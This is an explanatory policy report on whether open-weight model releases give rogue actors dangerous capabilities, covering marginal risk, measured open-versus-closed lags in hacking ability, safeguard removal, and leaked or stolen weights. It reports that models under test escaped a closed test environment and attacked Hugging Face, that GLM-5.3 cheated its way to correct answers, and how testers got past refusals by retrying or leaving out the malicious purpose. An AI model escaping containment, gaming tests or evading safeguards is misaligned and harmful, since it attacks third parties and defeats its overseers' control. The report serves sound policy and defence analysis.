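# Would rogue actors obtain dangerous AI capabilities without open-weight model releases?

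## The claim and how it can be tested

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. As models get better at tasks such as breaking into computer systems or working with dangerous pathogens, governments and companies argue over whether developers should still publish the strongest ones. Much of that argument depends on a guess about what rogue actors would obtain if no one published models, a situation nobody has observed. A rogue actor here means a person or group outside any government that wants to use AI to cause serious harm.

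### Weights and safeguards

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. The model learns these numbers in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output, according to a July 2024 report on published models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

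An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The most capable models at any given time make up the frontier.

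Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of abuse, ban abusers, and train the models to refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of these safeguards are lost when a model's weights are published. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, and the developer can't monitor or ban users because it no longer sees their requests. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can also remove the trained refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically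 to switch off safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning, though it may weaken some useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard survives enough fine-tuning on enough data, and think developers can only hope to make removing it laborious.

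Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to give help it should refuse, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which can weaken refusals. But the developer of a closed model can still change or withdraw it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not recall. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who already has a copy. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party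 controls.

### What it means to obtain a capability

When people on either side speak of rogue actors "getting" a dangerous capability, they can mean at least three things: the actor can query a model that someone else runs, it has the weights, or it can adapt the weights to its own purpose and run them on enough hardware to do serious work.

These differ widely in how long access lasts and how much hardware it requires. A customer with a stolen credit card can query a frontier model right away but can lose the account within a day. Someone with a copy of the weights has them permanently, but a frontier model is far too big to run on a laptop. Tse and colleagues say that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and that at the frontier, well-resourced actors therefore pose most of the risk from people repurposing such models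 themselves.

Rogue actors don't each need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because one skilled team can do it and publish the result for others to download. They don't need their own hardware either, since companies rent out computing power and some host open-weight models as a service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these hosts know which models they run and could do some of the monitoring that the developer no longer can. Cloud companies therefore keep a little control over published models that are too large to run on private hardware.

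### Who the rogue actors are

Money and skill determine which of the three kinds of access an actor can use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compiles what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. Lone individuals spent the least. The 2010 stabbing of the British member of parliament Stephen Timms, for example, cost the attacker at most $75. Small groups spent somewhat more, but of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. A single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for running large models, sells for about $40,000, so even a budget near $50,000 would have covered one chip and little else.

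Organised crime groups have more money. Zhang puts the cost of campaigns by Conti, a ransomware gang, at between one and ten million dollars, the same range as large-scale malicious fine-tuning of an open model. Spending by large terrorist organisations varies widely. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in 1995, spent around $69 million on its sarin programme. Even that is well below the cost of developing a leading AI model.

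A rogue actor's skill is not very closely related to their money. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000, and no AI experience beyond ordinary chat apps. Such a person would have little use for a rack of AI chips but might find sustained help from an AI model quite useful.

Open-weight releases make less difference to a rich state, which can train its own models or have its intelligence service steal one from a company. States also have territory and governments that other states can threaten or bargain with. But rogue actors could get a powerful model from a state that had built or stolen one, if the state gave a copy to an armed group it sponsors, lost control of a copy, or published the model. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute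 (UNIDIR), announced a project on how non-state actors might access, develop or divert AI. It described the subject as relatively underexplored, with most discussion so far limited to autonomous weapons reaching armed groups.

### Marginal risk

The usual measure for judging a release is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it. NTIA applied the term to models with widely available weights and set three conditions. The risk must be greater with published weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from non-AI tools, such as search engines, and from lesser AI models. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from those already published.

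Kapoor and colleagues had set out a procedure a few months earlier. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, and only then assesses how much risk open models add. The analyst then considers how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own two trial runs, they found that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws describes the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's.

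For a single actor and a single capability, the idea reduces to a rough formula:

marginal risk ≈ (chance of access with the release − chance of access without it) × (extra harm expected from access)

This treats access as all or nothing, which the previous pages give reason to doubt, but it separates two arguments that people often treat as one. People who say terrorists would get the model anyway are claiming that the first factor is small, while people who say terrorists could learn nothing from a model that they couldn't find in a library are claiming that the second factor is small.

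Researchers can measure part of the second factor by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their results. The difference is called uplift. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with internet search. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the argument that "it's all on the internet anyway" is now much weaker. The answer now depends more on the first factor, which no laboratory trial can measure.

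### Compared with what?

"Without the release" can refer to several baselines. Kapoor and colleagues allow for the present state of affairs, a closed release of the same model, and hypothetical baselines. In practice, companies vary in which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models.

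The answer can depend entirely on whether the comparison removes one release or all of them. Suppose developers A and B each publish an equally capable model, and a certain criminal group has a 60 percent chance of obtaining the capability if at least one model is public and a 10 percent chance if neither is (these numbers are invented). If only one developer withheld its model, the chance would stay at 60 percent because the other model would still be public. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its own release added nothing. If both withheld their models, the chance would fall by 50 percentage points.

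A partial restriction binds only some developers, users or countries. In the example, it is a law that applies to A but not to B, and it achieves nothing. If B's model arrives six months after A's, the law delays access by six months, so the lag between closed and open models matters a great deal. A general restriction, under which no developer anywhere publishes weights above some level of capability, would reduce the chance to 10 percent, which represents every route other than publication. It is a thought experiment, because no existing body could impose it. But an argument against a partial restriction ("the Chinese models are out there already") does not apply to a general one, and evidence that a general restriction would work is weak support for a national law.

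NTIA's third condition compares a new release with the present world, including all existing releases. This is sensible for an agency advising on the next model, since earlier releases can't be undone. But a long run of releases can each pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues warn about this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a "boiling frog" dynamic. NTIA also saw the danger, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It recognized, too, that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after the model's release. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor for warning signs, including the abilities of the leading closed models, which it expected open models to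 match "within months or years".

### The two claims

The strongest argument that rogue actors would get dangerous capabilities anyway is that there are many other routes to them, and a restriction fails if it leaves even one open. Employees can reach the weights on company servers, and spies will try to. Customers can query the model, and some of them will lie about who they are. The cost of building a comparable model also keeps falling. On this view, a ban on publishing weights gives up benefits that are certain, for researchers and defenders among others, in return for a delay of unknown length.

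Few organisations say outright that rogue actors would obtain the same capabilities without open-weight releases. The software platform GitHub came close in its comments to NTIA. It argued that open models should be judged against closed AI, books and internet search, and concluded that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and wrote that "open weights should be allowed, even at the frontier level". Neither made the claim itself, but positions like theirs must rely on it increasingly as models become more dangerous.

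The opposing claim is that open-weight releases give rogue actors dangerous capabilities they would not otherwise obtain. Every other route requires money, skill, time or a willingness to risk arrest, and most rogue actors lack at least one of these. Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these requirements for everyone, permanently. Tse and colleagues write that a single release "exposes a model to every tier at once", from ordinary users to well-funded organisations, with no way to admit some and exclude others. They do not want open releases to end, and their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered broader and API access, and published the weights last. The wider dispute intensified again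 in July 2026, with an industry letter and a reply from Anthropic.

Both claims are easy to overstate. With the first, people can easily go from saying that someone could steal a model to saying that everyone who wants it will have it. With the second, they can mistake being able to download a model for being able to use it.

### The routes to examine

If the weights of powerful models stayed private, a rogue actor would have five main ways left. They lead to different kinds of access.

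| Route | What the actor ends up with | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak: someone with legitimate access passes the weights on | The full weights | Not once copies have spread |
| Theft: an intruder takes the weights | The full weights | Not once copies have spread |
| Unauthorised or paid access to a service | The ability to send queries | Yes, if it notices |
| Distillation: training a model on a stronger model's answers | The weights of an imitation | It can cut off further answers, but cannot recall the imitation |
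| Independent training | A model of the actor's own | No |

Know-how can also leak, which makes the last route cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. People can carry these methods in their memory as well as in code and documents, so one careless conversation can reveal them.

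Each route has a record of real attempts, which can be checked for who obtained what, what it cost them, how long they kept it, and whether anyone could take it back. The record is more complete for some routes than for others. Companies announce the accounts they have banned, and anyone can see a leak on a public website, but a thief who copied weights and kept quiet would leave nothing for the public to find. A lack of known thefts is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than a lack of known leaks is for leaks.

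## What published weights provide now: tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

How useful any other route is to a rogue actor depends on what anyone can already download for free. The best evidence is about hacking, because British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of several open-weight models during 2026. All of the models came from Chinese companies. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. Z.AI and Moonshot have since published stronger successors.

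### Open models against older closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models from earlier months.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two US models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

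A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

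AISI estimated from these results that open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose network result implies a longer delay. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI has probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance, as a criminal group with a few weeks to spare could.

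### Safeguards and cost

The models' safeguards hardly slowed AISI down. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined refusals more closely in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It sent the model 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI then asked it to complete ten tasks in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), without mentioning any malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of these, although its trained refusals were still in place. An attacker who leaves out the reason for a request therefore has little need of a jailbreak.

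CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without using Z.AI's service, and a criminal group could do the same.

Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. His account is evidence that hackers were interested in the model, but not that they had used it in an attack.

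Cost is also a minor obstacle. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network attack would cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

But those prices are for a hosted service, and an actor that wanted its own hardware would pay far more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of eighteen H100 chips. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $700,000. Conti could have afforded them, but a lone attacker would have to rent hardware.

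### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after its launch on July 16 and before Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a small selection of tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for two of those tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for crashing V8 and more for controlling what V8 does. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

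The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent. The gap was wider at the top level, code execution, which the leading US models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, so its score came entirely from partial credit. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

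K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in route to the goal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

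The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, and the public cannot buy the models in that state. Comparing 32 with 76 percent therefore shows how much the models differ in ability, but not how much more help a criminal could get from a US model than from K3. Measuring that would require testing the US models with their safeguards on, while people try to get around them.

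### Models published since July

July's results were out of date within months. In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the extra work had achieved little. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which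 competes with Z.AI and gains from both findings, but their result on safeguards fits what the two government institutes saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Irregular, a security company, had more mixed results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but also violated instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Some test scores may therefore overstate its skill, and a criminal would also have trouble using a model that ignores instructions.

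The clearest sign of change since July came from the research organisation Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit took about $1,000 of computing. Firefox and V8 are different targets, so this result does not show a rise from K3's zero out of 41. It does show that by October an open-weight model could produce working attacks on a current browser at that cost.

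Moonshot took a different precaution with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier recounts that when Moonshot launched the model on October 24, it described how it had reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Moonshot released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, uses three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones to compare K3.1 Pro with a closed Anthropic model from June.

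On one of the three networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Every machine on that network ran antivirus software. Neither model finished the hardest network. Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that K3.1 Pro refused nothing and that each successful run cost about $42.

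Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Still, an open-weight model can now sometimes break into a network that follows basic security advice, which is much more than GLM-5.2 could do in June. Moonshot's precaution evidently left the model enough skill for this, perhaps because much of a network attack involves steps other than writing exploits.

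### How researchers calculate the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI uses the simplest method, which is to find the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's and count the months between their releases.

CAISI first combines many tests into one score per model, using a technique from the design of school and psychological exams. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of the model solving the task is

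p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. On its published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 percent of the time. Using this method, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months.

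Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the index that covers only hacking, and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human, put the lag on hacking at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

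Another method measures the time between the first closed model passing a certain benchmark score and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, the lag measured this way was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers.

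| Measurement | What it covers | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | All subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average since January | 4 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
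| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | Successive open models | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private benchmarks | Successive open models | 8–10 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, to publication of weights |

### Why the figures disagree

Open models may do better on public benchmarks than on private ones because their developers train on similar tasks or fail to keep published questions out of the training data. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.AI placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had written. If this is common, most of the figures understate the lag on real work. But private tests can underrate Chinese models, because testers often run them through other companies' servers to protect their questions,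 and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on which skills are tested. CAISI's figures show open models closer to the frontier on hacking than in general, while Epoch AI's show them further behind on hacking. According to notes on jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch's hacking index draws on about 15 benchmarks that mostly involve building exploits. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were weakest at that skill. AISI's 70 tasks cover a wider range of skills.

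The gap in points can also change while the lag in months stays the same, because closed models improve in jumps. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts the lag at five months. OpenAI's best model when K2.6 came out was GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while the lag stayed at five months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 7.8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which, taken at face value, would allow almost any lag from zero to eight months.

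All of these methods can measure how long open models took to match an ability only after they have matched it, so they leave out abilities that open models have not matched yet. In July, nobody could say how long Kimi K3's successors would need to achieve code execution as often as the leading US models. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

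The best-supported estimate of the lag in hacking is four to seven months. It is much less certain whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. All the recent estimates, however, are under a year.

### Time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and fix weaknesses before everyone gets similar abilities without safeguards. Security teams with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

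After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. The Firefox result shows that publishing the fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. A six-month lag does little for a company that takes six months to update its computers, or for one when neither it nor its suppliers have access to the closed model.

In June, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could still keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). This is a strong argument about one company's decision to withhold one model.

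It works less well against a general restriction, under which the wait would depend on the next-fastest route. For a given actor it can be written as

wait under a general restriction = the shortest of the waits for a leak, theft, distillation, paid access or independent training

Restricting open releases delays an actor by the time its quickest alternative would take, minus the present lag before an open model arrives. If that lag is six months, the restriction doesn't delay a group that could steal the model in three months, but it delays a group whose quickest alternative takes three years by two and a half years. (These numbers are invented.) The delay must be calculated separately for each actor, because an open release reaches everyone on the same day, while a thief may keep the weights private. The calculation also ignores how long each kind of access lasts.

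A restriction that began now would also leave more capable models available than one that began in June, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders use published weights too. In July 2026 an intruder broke into some of the systems behind Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous AI agent. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a company machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

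Hugging Face wanted AI models to help examine a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

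Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI said that models it had been testing had escaped their closed test environment and carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found that an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The intrusion therefore shows that keeping the research model's weights private did not contain its abilities, but it is not evidence of what criminals do with open-weight models.

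The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. The incident is good evidence that safeguards on commercial services can hinder urgent and legitimate work, and that running a model on a company's own machines avoids the problem. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the weights of the most capable models, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was months behind the frontier. A general restriction on releasing weights would have left that model available if its threshold were high enough.

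Commercial providers could also approve security teams in advance so that their requests aren't blocked. The team would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company during an emergency, unless the provider let it run the model privately. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

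Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further and argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to set up a very large model during an intrusion, which few hospitals could do.

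## Leaked and stolen weights: from LLaMA to today's closed laboratories

If developers stopped publishing weights, a rogue actor could still wait for a copy to leak. Outsiders put private weights online in 2022, 2023 and 2024, where anyone could download them. Those models are long obsolete, and the leading closed laboratories don't send their best weights to outside researchers as Meta did in 2023, but these leaks remain the best-known cases in which private weights reached the general public.

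### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, which Meta did not release publicly. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society groups and company laboratories case by case, under a noncommercial research licence meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

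The arrangement lasted about a week. On March 3 a torrent of LLaMA, a download shared over BitTorrent, appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that the user, "llamanon", posted the 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions. CyberScoop noted that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own GitHub page for the model.

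Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and GitHub removed at least one user's copy after a copyright complaint. The torrent had no central copy to remove, so these requests made LLaMA slightly harder to find but did not remove the copies people already had.

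The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed less concern about open models in general but said this leak had a perverse effect, because bad actors would use the weights freely while careful researchers would respect Meta's copyright. A Stanford team, for instance, withheld the weights of Alpaca, a model it had built on LLaMA.

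In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and later released stronger models. The leak therefore preceded an official public release by only about four months. The leak is good evidence that gated sharing fails quickly, but weak evidence about how much harm a leak would do if no open release followed.

### NovelAI and Mistral

In October 2022, intruders got into NovelAI's code repositories, and the company's software and the weights of its image generator soon circulated as a torrent. NovelAI sold a story-writing service and had just added the generator, which was built on the open-weight model Stable Diffusion.

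In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner recognise them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and miqu. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders.

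### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose that n people or organisations hold a copy of the weights, and that each has a chance p of letting it out in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Meta had approved 1,000 holders, each with a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the model within a year, the formula would give about a 99 percent chance of at least one leak. For three laboratories that each have a 2 percent chance of losing their weights in that year, it gives about 6 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why the LLaMA leak is weak evidence about closed laboratories. With that many holders, a leak is almost certain even if each one is fairly trustworthy.

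Even at 6 percent a year, the same three laboratories would have a 26 percent chance of at least one loss over five years.

Even a single laboratory may have many holders of its weights, because many employees may be able to read them and copies may sit in several data centres. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' own laptops sometimes still held weights, though laboratories were increasingly confining them to data centres. RAND recommends interfaces that let employees use a model without being able to copy it. This reduces the number of holders inside the company, and is feasible because few jobs require reading the whole file.

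The record can't establish whether 2 percent is realistic. Nobody published stolen weights of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google between the end of 2022 and the end of 2026, a total of twelve laboratory-years. But even if each laboratory had a 22 percent chance of such a theft every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none over that period. The record therefore rules out little beyond very high rates of published theft.

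A general restriction would also change n, because companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI, which now publish their weights, would have to start guarding them. Suppose twelve developers had models above the threshold. Six have a 2 percent annual chance of a leak, and the other six, with less experience of secrecy, have a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one leak would be 53 percent a year, mostly because of the second group. A rogue actor who needs a certain capability can use any model that has it, so the least secure developer above the threshold matters more than the best-defended one.

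The independence assumption is doubtful too. Laboratories buy the same chips and use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. Leaks would then come in clusters, and the formula would somewhat overstate the chance of at least one leak.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report is the usual reference on what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion and armed break-in. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class.

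| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with common tools | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
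| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

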